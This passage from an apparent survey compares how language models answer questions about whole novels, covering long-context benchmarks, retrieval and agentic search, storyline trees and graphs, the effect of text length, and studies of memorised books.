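The questions about meaning in *NovelQA* have definite answers, but they concern a sentence or symbol rather than a theme. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each answered about 32% of them correctly, doing worse on those about minor details. GPT-4 got 62% right on the questions about meaning that required several passages, though the percentages suggest that there were only 34 of these. That was almost twice its average for all multi-passage questions. *KRISTEVA* (2025) takes 1,331 multiple-choice questions from college exams on close reading, the detailed analysis of a literary text's language,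 but a model only has to choose among the interpretations supplied.

### Finding a critic's evidence

Published criticism can be used to test whether a model can find evidence for an interpretation. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) took 292 excerpts from scholarly articles, each quoting one of seven novels, and removed the quotation. They gave the model the entire novel, which ranged from 45,000 to 125,000 tokens, and asked it to supply the missing passage.

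Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right passage in 64.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 51.0%. A person with a degree in English literature who had read the novels also attempted 40 of the excerpts, with plot summaries and the ability to search the text. This expert got 22 right and Gemini got 25, a difference too small to show that the model is better. Gemini took about 45 seconds per excerpt and the expert about 12 minutes. Gemini's accuracy rose to about 80% on excerpts in which the critic discusses the wording of the passage closely and so repeats some of it.

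In one example from *The Scarlet Letter*, the critic calls the villain Chillingworth a figure of melodrama at the moment he recognises Hester. The expert chose the passage in which horror twists across his face like a snake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 all chose a description of his appearance and uneven shoulders, which the expert had considered and rejected as less melodramatic.

An answer marked wrong can also be reasonable. For an excerpt about the trial in *Frankenstein*, Gemini and the expert independently chose the same passage about the public's reaction, but the critic had quoted a different one. The test therefore probably underestimates both. It also measures only part of interpretation, because the critic has already found the theme and the model supplies a single passage. The comparison questions in WILDTRACE require evidence from several parts of a book, but they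 are about how particular episodes differ, not how a theme develops.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, and it uses short questions. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with reference answers, and experts graded the responses of 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The correct answer is that it doesn't, because Othello speaks these lines before he suspects her. A model has to place the speech correctly in the play to see this, just as it would have to place Harriet's memory correctly in the Cole novel.

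Even the strongest models still struggled with misleading assumptions like this one, and with ambiguity and literary style. The questions are short and come without the full work, so long context does not cause these weaknesses. A larger window or better attention would not by itself remove them, and they would probably also affect how a model interprets a whole novel.

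## Reading in parts: search, notes and repeated passes

When a model reads the full text, its attention has to pick out the burning of Harriet's letter from the Cole novel's 185,000 tokens. Other methods select passages for the model to read, or have it work through the book in pieces. These methods can handle books longer than the context window and often cost less, but each can leave out the burning of the letter.

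### Cutting up the book and searching it

The simplest method is single-pass retrieval:

1. A program cuts the book into chunks, often of 512 tokens. The Cole novel makes about 360.
2. An embedding model, which is a language model trained for search, turns each chunk into one list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The same model embeds the question, and the program scores each chunk by the dot product of the two lists.
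4. The language model receives the chunks with the highest scores and answers from them alone.

With three chunks, the model reads 1,536 tokens, less than 1% of the novel. That is probably enough to answer "Who burned the letter?", because the chunk with the fire contains everything the question mentions. For "Why does Harriet give up her share of the house?", the closest chunks probably come from the quarrel and from earlier talk about the sale. The burning scene mentions a letter and a candle but no house, so the search doesn't retrieve it, and the model has to explain Harriet's decision from the quarrel alone.

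Cutting the text into chunks can also remove context. If a boundary splits the scene, one chunk contains the father's words of forgiveness, and the next shows a woman burning a sheet of paper with no hint of what is on it.

Some systems use keyword search instead of embeddings. The standard method, BM25, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding names, but it misses a passage that describes the same thing in different words.

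### What a single embedding cannot do

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on searches that use one embedding per text. Suppose a book has n chunks, and for every possible set of k chunks there should be some question that ranks exactly those k at the top. Each embedding has d numbers and length 1, and each wanted chunk must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ. Then

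C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k chunks.

The proof starts with two different sets, whose question embeddings are u and v. Some chunk a belongs only to the first set and some chunk b only to the second, so a's score must exceed b's by at least 2γ under u, and b's must exceed a's by at least 2γ under v. Adding these conditions gives (u − v) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ. Since a and b have length 1, a − b has length at most 2, so u and v must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, that ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many.

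For a single novel, this limit is easy to satisfy. A search meant to help explain Harriet's surrender has to return the fire and the quarrel, one of 64,620 possible pairs among 360 chunks. With γ = 0.1, roughly the usual value, the bound requires only five dimensions. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without any text to represent, they needed more dimensions than the bound, and the curve they fitted to the results gives about 36 for a search to be able to return every pair among 360 chunks. The embedding models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. The limit matters more for large collections and long lists of results. For sets of 1,000 chunks from a collection of a million, equivalent to about 2,800 such novels, the bound is 3,296 dimensions.

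Real embedding models fail long before they reach the proven limit. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short texts that each list things an invented person likes. Each question asks who likes a particular thing, and two texts are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts among their first 100 results. With only 46 texts, for which 12 dimensions are enough in principle, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct texts in its top two. Training a model on similar questions hardly helped.

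A chunk of a novel poses a similar problem, because one list of numbers has to represent everything in it. The burning takes up about a hundred tokens, and the other 400 in its chunk might describe a dinner and the father's illness.

BM25 scored almost perfectly on LIMIT because the questions repeat the words of the texts. Replacing the liked things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut its score on the small version by about 89%, and most embedding models then beat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 texts and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, so it could compare the full wording of each, and it answered every question correctly.

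The proof does not cover methods that give each text several embeddings, or searches that may make some mistakes. It also does not predict which sets of passages a particular model will fail to find.

### Letting the model search again

In agentic retrieval, the language model writes the searches itself. It might first search for Harriet's share of the house and find the quarrel, in which Edwin shouts that their father died without a word to him. The model might then guess that there was a message and search for a letter from the father to Edwin. The second search can find chapter 3, even though that chapter shares almost no words with the original question. If the model stops after finding the quarrel, it misses the letter.

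*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared single-pass retrieval, agentic retrieval and full-text reading on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The novels range from *The Invisible Man*, at 69,098 tokens, to *Les Misérables*, at 808,272. Each search returned the three closest 512-token chunks, and a model could search up to eight times, so it read at most 12,288 tokens of the book.

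A model wrote the questions from plot summaries in Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, together with matching chunks of the novels. Its instructions were to write questions that required several passages and had a short, definite answer. Filters then removed questions whose answers a model with web search could not confirm, questions about obscure details, and questions that any of four strong models could answer without the book. About a tenth of the 11,584 questions remained. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found 95 fully correct. Because a search had supplied the chunks, the test may slightly favour retrieval.

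Du and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, four of them both with and without reasoning. On average, the models answered 48.1% of the questions correctly with single-pass retrieval, 55.8% with agentic retrieval and 27.7% when reading the full text.

The full-text average is misleading because a book that did not fit in a model's window counted as a failure. Qwen3-235B ran with a 32,000-token window, too small for any of the novels, and scored zero. No model with a window of 200,000 tokens or less scored above 14.5%. The four models with million-token windows, one of them tested in two versions, averaged 68.4% with the full text, 55.1% with agentic retrieval and 48.0% with single-pass retrieval.

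Du and colleagues also scored each model only on the books that fit in its context window. The table shows some of these results and the share of full-text answers that did not follow the required format.

| Model | Single-pass retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text | Full-text answers in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 53.5% | 65.9% | 2.3% |
| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
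| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 51.4% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 0.3% |
| Average of all 14 versions that could read any book | 51.5% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 9.6% |

On average, full text scored 10.9 points higher than single-pass retrieval and 4.4 higher than agentic retrieval, but it was the best method for only seven of the 14 versions. Agentic retrieval was best for six. In most of those six, the model often failed to put its full-text answer in the required format, which the prompt specified before the whole novel. Among the answers it formatted correctly, o1 was right on about 75%, well above its score with searches. The other exception was GPT-4.1 mini, a weak model that could take in every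 book but gained nothing from doing so.

### Why searches stop too early

Single-pass retrieval gave nearly the same score whichever model answered, from 43.5% to 52.3%. On two thirds of the questions, either every model was right or every model was wrong, which suggests the outcome depended largely on the three retrieved chunks. With agentic retrieval, this happened on only a quarter of the questions, and 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved in a single pass were solved by at least one.

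Agentic scores ranged from 40.3% to 64.8%, and overconfidence accounts for part of the spread. Du and colleagues measured it in the single-pass test, where a model could say that the chunks did not contain the answer. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 39.7% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 12.3% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. More overconfident models tended to have higher single-pass scores (a rank correlation of 0.5) and lower agentic scores (0.6).

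Suppose that after each search a model answers correctly with probability a, answers wrongly with probability e, and otherwise searches again. Its single-pass accuracy is simply a. With no limit on searches, its agentic accuracy is

a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a / (a + e).

If a is 0.2, a model with a 5% chance of answering wrongly at each step eventually answers correctly 80% of the time, and one with a 20% chance does so 50% of the time. A wrong guess does no harm in a single pass, where the alternative is no answer, but in a longer search it removes every later chance to find the right passage. An overconfident model asked about Harriet would read the quarrel, answer that she was tired of arguing about money, and never reach chapter 3. The formula assumes that every search has the same chance of success, which is unrealistic because later searches build on earlier ones.

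Accuracy also fell for every model as the number of searches rose. Du and colleagues suggest that harder questions need more searches, and that each search brings in more passages that could mislead the model. Their data cannot separate these explanations, so the decline is not a reason to limit a model to a few searches.

All three methods did worse on longer books. Accuracy was lower on the whole set than on books of up to 128,000 tokens, by 6.8 points for single-pass retrieval, 6.3 for full text and 5.5 for agentic retrieval. The whole set includes the short books, so the gaps between short and longer books are larger, at about 8, 7 and 6 points. A search returns three chunks however long the book is, so retrieval probably gets worse because longer books have more chunks competing for those three places. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full text, was about as accurate on the longest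 books as on the shortest.

### More excerpts

Karpinska and colleagues tested how much of a novel a search has to return. They used BM25 to rank excerpts averaging 285 words by their similarity to a claim, and gave GPT-4o the top 5, 25 or 50. The table compares these runs with GPT-4o reading the whole book. The full-text run left out books too long for the window, so the figures for the shared pairs give a fairer comparison.

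| What GPT-4o received | All pairs attempted | Shared pairs (353 or 354) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 58.2% |

With fifty excerpts, on average 17% of a book, GPT-4o came within about seven points of the full-text score and matched Claude 3 Opus reading whole books.

With only five excerpts, GPT-4o rejected 90.0% of the false claims but accepted only 33.7% of the true ones, probably because it treated missing evidence as a sign that a claim was false. With 50 excerpts, it accepted 65.7% of the true claims.

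Accuracy also depended on how much text was needed to judge a pair. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 45.8% when a longer passage was necessary, and 41.4% when the whole book was. The first figure is based on about 15 pairs. Karpinska and colleagues attribute the weakness on whole-book claims to the order of the excerpts, which BM25 arranges by rank instead of by their place in the story. A model that receives Harriet's memory of Dorcas at the grate before the burning itself could easily take them for two separate events.

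### Notes, trees and graphs

Notes can restore some of the order and connections that a search loses. A running summary does so only if the model recognises at chapter 3 that the letter will matter. A model that knows the question while taking notes is more likely to record the letter, but it may still miss how a burned letter relates to a house.

*Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) uses notes to find relevant parts of a book instead of replacing the book with them. A model divides each chapter into scenes, which are stretches with a consistent time, place and focus, and writes a title, a synopsis and a statement of significance for each. From these notes it identifies the main storylines and divides them into narrower ones, forming a four-level tree. To answer a question, the model gets the tree and the 20 scenes that best match the question. It can then answer or search again using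 the title of a storyline, for up to ten rounds.

Each search returns the original text of the scenes, so the model can still find details missing from the notes. For the Cole novel, the tree might contain a storyline about the breach between brother and sister, which would lead the model from the quarrel back to chapter 3. But the model writes the notes one chapter at a time. If it interprets the fire as an outburst of grief, the statement of significance may link it to the wrong storyline.

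The table shows accuracy on three tests built on novels and other stories, with the open model Qwen3-235B. Models had to answer in their own words.

| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, cut to fit the window | 33.7% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
| Running notes (MemAgent) | 30.0% | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| Several agents, each with a chunk (Tree of Agents) | 38.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
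| Storyline tree | 40.3% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

With a smaller Qwen3 model, repeated searches without the tree came within 2.5 points of the tree on DetectiveQA and within one point on NovelQA. Much of the tree's advantage on these two benchmarks therefore comes from searching more than once. On LiteraryQA, the tree was ahead by 6.2 points. Retrieving 200 scenes at once was no better than retrieving 20.

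The gains on NovelQA also came from the easier questions. Compared with Tree of Agents, the storyline tree was 9.2 points better on questions that needed one passage and 10.2 points better on questions about minor details. It was 0.2 points worse on questions that needed several passages and 4.4 points worse on questions about relationships. Ou and Lapata suggest that relationships depend on subtle evidence in particular scenes, which broad storylines do not capture.

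A graph records a story as names joined by relations. A graph of the Cole novel might include "Harriet burned the letter", "the father wrote the letter", "the letter forgives Edwin" and "Dorcas saw the burning". A program can then follow the relations from Edwin and Harriet to the letter without any shared wording, which a similarity search cannot do. A graph can also merge "Mrs Pell" and "Dorcas" into one character.

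In *Beyond Linear Context*, Fu (2026) tried this with a small nine-billion-parameter model on 234 multiple-choice questions about 30 detective novels in Chinese translation. The graph-building model first selected the passages that advance the plot, skipping description and scene-setting. It then extracted people, things and relations, each with a supporting quotation. With the best method of using the graphs, the small model answered 53.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for ordinary retrieval, 51.3% for a compressed version of the book, 46.2% for the last 50,000 characters, and 40.2% for the question alone. None of the differences between the graphs and the three other ways of supplying the book remained significant after Fu corrected for multiple comparisons.

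Readers had marked the paragraphs containing the clues for each question. Graphs built with an older method covered only 16% of these paragraphs, and those built with a newer method covered 73%. A search cannot recover a clue that the graph doesn't contain. Clues in detective stories often look like scenery, so a detail such as a housemaid standing by a grate could easily be left out when the graph is built. The small model's reasoning was also a limit. Even when given every marked paragraph, it correctly answered only about half to three fifths of the questions in the version of the test that did not favour one answer position.

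A graph without dates would also list Dorcas in both Thornby and Leeds. *Narrative World Model* (2026) addresses this with a graph that tracks the state of the story over time, including who knows a secret and when they learned it. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered multi-step questions from retrieved evidence, it did significantly better with this graph than with Graphiti/Zep, a general-purpose memory system for AI agents, even after the researchers rebuilt Graphiti's graph with their own extraction method.

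*ComoRAG* (2025) combines notes with repeated search. Its index holds the original chunks, summaries of chunks on similar subjects, and summaries of consecutive chunks in plot order. If the first search does not produce an answer, the model writes new queries, notes how each result bears on the question, merges these notes with earlier ones and tries again, up to five times. In one example, the question is why a woman who never writes letters suddenly buys ink. A single search finds only a vague clue about a cut-out newspaper. Further searches show that she had recognised a photograph, hoped to sell the story, and meant to write to the newspaper.

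With GPT-4o mini, this system answered 72.9% of the multiple-choice questions about novels in InfiniteBench. Removing the new queries lowered the score to 55.0%, and removing the original chunks lowered it to 52.0%, so summaries could not replace the text. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds.

GPT-4o mini scored only 30.6% when given the books directly, but this is a weak baseline because the books average more than 200,000 tokens and the researchers cut them off at 128,000. With GPT-4.1, *ComoRAG* reached 78.2%. In Stanford's tests, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 97% of 100 questions from the same set when given the full text, though only for the shorter books. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a strong model doesn't need the elaborate index when it can take in the whole novel.

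### A model that calls itself

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the text in a programming session, outside the main model's window. The model first receives only the text's length and first few words. It then writes short programs that print passages, search for words, or cut the text into pieces and send each piece to another call of a language model with an empty window. The programs store the replies and pass only short extracts from them to the main model.

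This suits counting. To find how many letters Harriet writes, a program can have a model list the letters in each of the fifty chapters, then add up the lists. Each call covers about 3,700 tokens, so little other text competes for the model's attention, and the program does the addition exactly.

The table shows average scores and costs for GPT-5 reading the text directly and for the recursive version, in which GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. None of the tasks uses novels. The first is the artificial half of *Oolong*, the counting test, and the second is a variant that requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

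| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5, direct | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong, artificial lists | 131,000 | 44.0% ($0.14) | 56.0% ($0.43) |
| Oolong, pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1% ($0.16) | 58.0% ($0.33) |
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0% ($0.13) | 62.0% ($0.11) |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0% (too long) | 91.3% ($0.99) |

Some of the direct scores are low only because the text did not fit in the context window. The first two rows are more informative because those texts fit easily. On the documents, a system that repeatedly condensed what it had read scored 70.5%.

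Zhang and colleagues found that the median recursive run cost less than the median direct one, but the average recursive run sometimes cost more because a few runs went badly and kept launching new calls. Models that are weaker at programming also benefit less. Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0% on the artificial lists when its calls could not launch further calls, but 26.0% and 32.0% when they could, because its programs often contained errors and each level of calls added more.

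The entries in these lists are independent of one another, but the chapters of a novel are not. If a program asks of each chapter, "What here explains why Harriet gives up the house?", the call that reads chapter 3 doesn't have the text of the quarrel and may answer that nothing does. Book summaries that merge separate chapter summaries have the same weakness. A recursive model can return to chapter 3 with a better question after another call reports Edwin's shout. It can also do worse if, to save money, it first searches for "house" and "sale" and sends only the matching chapters to other calls.

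### Accuracy against cost

Reading less does not always cost less. The table estimates the input cost of one question about an average novel of 130,000 tokens at GPT-6 Astra's prices, except that the last row assumes OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra reads the chapters. The right-hand column gives the kind of question or book for which the evidence favours each method.

| Method | Input cost | Strongest for |
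|---|---|---|
| Full text, first question | $1.30 | Motives and links between chapters |
| Full text, book already cached | $0.13 | The same, when there are several questions |
| One search, three chunks | $0.02 | A fact that the question names |
| One search, 50 excerpts | $0.19 | Facts that need a sentence or two of evidence |
| Eight searches, three chunks each | up to $0.17 | Books longer than the window |
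| Every chapter in a separate call | $0.13 | Counts and complete lists |

For a single question about a book, retrieval is much cheaper than giving the model the whole text. For a second question, using the cached novel costs less than giving the model 50 excerpts, and about as much as a long series of searches. Trees and graphs require a model to process the whole book before the first question, so they save money only if a cheap model builds them or readers ask many questions.

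In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues spent $330 on all their retrieval runs, or about five cents per claim. The full-text runs with six closed models cost about $8,000, or roughly a dollar per claim. Caching has since removed most of that difference for anyone who asks several questions in a row.

When a novel fits in a strong model's context window, the best evidence favours giving the model the full text. Most of these comparisons use models from 2024 and 2025. Later models are better at finding passages in long texts and at carrying out multi-step tasks, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

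Searching helps a great deal when a book does not fit in a model's context window. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, whose window holds 200,000 tokens, answered 64.8% of all the SagaScale questions correctly by searching, compared with 13.9% from the full text.

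## Separating the effect of length from difficulty and from memory of the book

The models tested on SagaScale scored about six to eight points lower on novels of more than 128,000 tokens than on shorter ones, but length may not be the cause. Longer novels usually have more characters and more plot, so questions about them can be harder. Many are also classics that appear in training data, and a model that remembers *Les Misérables* can answer some questions about it even if it uses the text in its window badly. Harder questions therefore overstate the effect of length, while memory masks part of it.

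### Different books, different questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, whatever the length of the book. If 80% of the questions about short novels are easy but only 30% of those about long novels are, the model scores 82% on short novels and 62% on long ones. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in question difficulty, but it could be mistaken for an effect of length.

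Real tests show signs of such differences. SagaScale has about eight questions per novel for books under 128,000 tokens and 15 for books over 512,000. Du and colleagues had a model write the questions from Wikipedia summaries, and the longer novels may have longer summaries or more plot to ask about.

In *LongBench v2*, a general test of reasoning over long texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 67.2% on texts of up to 32,000 words, 56.3% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 71.0% on longer ones. Extra length is unlikely to raise the score, so probably either the questions about the longest texts are easier for the model or it remembers more of those texts.

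For WILDTRACE, Chen and colleagues collected a minimum number of questions for each combination of seven question types and seven length bands, so that the longest sources would not get most of the counterfactuals, the hardest type. Questions of the same type can still differ in difficulty, which may be why the best systems did better on the longest sources than on the next longest.

Some artificial tests give the model a harder task as the prompt gets longer. In OpenAI's Graphwalks, a model has to trace connections through a network, and a longer prompt contains a larger network. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that a falling score on such a test cannot show whether the length or the larger task caused the decline. A test can isolate the effect of length better by keeping the question and its evidence fixed and changing only the amount of other text.

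### One story cut to several lengths

Fiction.liveBench applies this design to fiction. It comes from Fiction.live, a site where writers share stories, and has 36 questions about 30 stories. According to the research group Epoch AI, each story exists in several versions, from the original down to nearly the shortest text that still contains the key details. To answer, a model must work out what characters think, the order of events, or what the text only implies.

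A short version of the Cole novel might keep the burning, Dorcas's remark to her neighbour, Edwin's return and the quarrel, in a few thousand tokens instead of 185,000. If a model can explain Harriet's surrender from the short version but not from the full novel, it can make the inference, and the extra text causes the failure.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to score 100% at 128,000 tokens on a long-context benchmark, according to *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. A later Decoder article reports that o3's score dropped sharply at 192,000 tokens, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. o3 had scored perfectly up to 8,000 tokens but dipped at 16,000 and 60,000.

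Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On a 36-question test, each question is worth 2.8 points. Gemini's 90.6% is not a possible score out of 36, but it matches 29 correct answers out of 32, so the score at that length may cover fewer questions. Either way, about three questions separated the two models at 128,000 tokens. If the models were equally good and disagreed on exactly three questions, all three would favour the same model one time in four. A score of 29 out of 32 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 75% and 98%, so o3's dips at 16,000 and 60,000 tokens may also be chance.

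The drop at 192,000 tokens is harder to dismiss, but it may reflect a lack of room to reason rather than a failure to use the text. o3's window of 200,000 tokens must hold the story, the reasoning and the answer, so a 192,000-token input leaves at most 8,000 tokens for reasoning and answering.

When a test compares versions of one story at different lengths, memory can only flatten the curve of accuracy against length. A model that remembers an answer from training can give it at every length, so its accuracy changes less than it would for an unknown story. Cutting the story also makes the relevant text easier to find, because someone who knows the answer chooses what to keep. In the shortest version, nearly every sentence is relevant and the model hardly has to search.

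Newer models have since replaced both. Fiction.liveBench also does not measure performance on a 300,000-token novel, because no version is longer than the original story.

### Adding text to a fixed question

Other researchers start from a short text and pad it. In Latent List, a task that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, a model carries out a fixed number of operations on a list in the programming language Python, while filler makes the prompt longer. Chroma reports that filler made of operations that cancel out lowered performance more than filler that only printed text. Padding therefore does more harm when it resembles the task. A novel contains many passages like this. For example, Harriet might write several letters to Edwin and tear them up, which changes nothing in the plot but resembles the event that matters.

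Chroma's own study uses simple questions. One is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer is a single sentence hidden among essays or scientific papers. The researchers wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence for each subject, some worded more like the question than others. They tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the sentence at 11 positions.

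In short texts, the stronger models found even the sentences that shared little wording with the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster on those sentences than on ones worded more like the question. The question and the sentence stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the drop. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, unlike in the "lost in the middle" experiments.

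The researchers then added distractors, such as advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, or advice from the classmate that the writer no longer believes. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop grew with the length of the text, and some distractors caused a larger drop than others. When models failed, the Claude models tended to say that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

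One test asked whether models have more trouble finding a sentence when the padding around it is on the same subject, but the results were inconclusive. When the padding was essays, models found a sentence about scientific papers more easily than one about writing, but when the padding was scientific papers, the sentence's subject hardly mattered.

All 18 models were better at finding a planted sentence when the sentences of the surrounding essays were shuffled than when the essays were intact. This is surprising, because one would expect a planted sentence to stand out more in an orderly text, and Chroma does not know why it happened. If the result carries over to fiction, a novel's continuity makes it particularly hard to search. It may not carry over, because the evidence in a novel is part of the story around it rather than planted.

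Chroma also used a more realistic test, LongMemEval, in which a model answers questions about its past conversations with a user. Chroma cleaned the data down to 306 questions and supplied either the whole history, which at about 113,000 tokens is nearly as long as an average novel, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and it wrongly answered that the history did not give the dates.

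Chroma's results suit its business, but researchers outside that business, at LMU Munich and Adobe, found much the same in NoLiMa, where reasoning models also lost a lot of accuracy as texts grew. The Decoder compares the two studies in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*.

NoCha comes closest to a padding experiment on published fiction, comparing a single short story with the whole collection containing it. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

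Extra text can also hurt a model that receives only excerpts. *SitEmb-v1.5* (2025), a study of search methods for stories, gave models the 3, 5 or 10 best-matching passages for each claim in the public part of NoCha, and performance sometimes declined as passages were added. The paper attributes this to distraction: once the search has found the key passage, most of the others are irrelevant, and models that reason less well lose focus. But GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 excerpts in the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the first few excerpts often missed the key passage and GPT-4o could ignore the irrelevant ones.

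Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind recommends removing irrelevant material from the prompt where possible. That works for a report with a long preface but is hard with a novel. A reader who cut Dorcas's wedding from the Cole novel as a digression would also cut the only link between Dorcas and Mrs Pell.

### Does more reasoning remove the effect?

In Chroma's tests on conversation histories, models that reasoned before answering did notably better with both the full history and the short version, but a gap between the two remained. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a bilingual test with 1,500 examples, found that reasoning substantially improves performance on long texts mainly in models trained to reason. Ordinary models told to think step by step gained little or got worse.

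Newer models do much better when they reason at length. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on MRCR show that length hardly affects the best models any more when they search among many similar passages. However, the requests in MRCR repeat the wording of the final question, which was the easiest condition in Chroma's experiments.

### When the model looks for mistakes

Length can also distort a result when a model is the judge. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that writes long stories chapter by chapter. To measure their consistency, the researchers have a second model list the contradictions in a story, then divide the number by the story's length:

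contradictions per 10,000 words = E / (W / 10,000),

where E is the number of contradictions and W the number of words. When the judge read whole stories, this rate dropped by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. The writing had not improved. The judge missed a growing share of the contradictions because it could not list them all in so long a text. By these rates, a story of 100,000 words has five times as much text as one of 20,000, but the judge finds only 1.8 times as many contradictions in it.

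The researchers therefore have the judge read a shorter stretch, close to the 8,000 to 10,000 words for which their test was designed, but still check one type of error over the whole story. Reading a short stretch gives a fair rate for local mistakes, but it cannot catch contradictions between distant chapters, such as a letter that burns in chapter 3 and turns up intact in chapter 45. A novelist who asks a model to check a manuscript faces the same choice between checking a short section and checking the whole book. If the model finds few errors in a long book, that is weak evidence that the book is consistent.

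### How much of a novel a model can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books each of 14 open-weight models had memorised. The researchers took 100-token passages from throughout each book, gave the model the first half of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half.

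Even a low probability of producing the 50-token continuation is strong evidence that a model has memorised the text, because the probability for a text it has not memorised is close to zero. If a model gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance, the chance of the whole continuation would be only 0.5% (0.9^50). The table gives the share of two books that lies in passages above a given probability. One of the books is *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

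| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on a collection that contains both novels, so a book's presence in the training data does not mean a model can recite it. Llama 3.1 70B has also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, but it could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. Most of the 200 books were hardly memorised by any model. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would memorise more of popular books, because other sources repeat their text.

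As a check, they tested four books published in 2025, after the training cutoff of the Llama 3.1 models. From one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only the copyright notice.

Commercial models have memorised books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced almost all of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. Settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

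A low recitation figure does not prove that a model has forgotten the book. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the training that stops chatbots from reciting books hides the memorised text without removing it.

A model can also learn a novel's plot from reviews, summaries and discussions, so it may be able to describe the ending of a book it cannot recite. For a reading test, it is more useful to measure how many of the questions a model can answer without the text than how much of the book it can recite.

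### Scores without the book

A closed-book test gives a model the questions but not the novel. The table lists closed-book results for five tests from earlier sections, with another score for comparison.

| Test | Without the text | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | GPT-4: 34.3% | GPT-4 with the text: 46.9% |
| PRELUDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 69% | Human readers: 82% |
| *Too Long, Didn't Model*, time elapsed | All models: about 0.75–0.90 out of 1 | The same with the text |
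| *Oolong*, role-playing transcripts | Best run: 6% | Best model with one episode, with partial credit: 64.7% |
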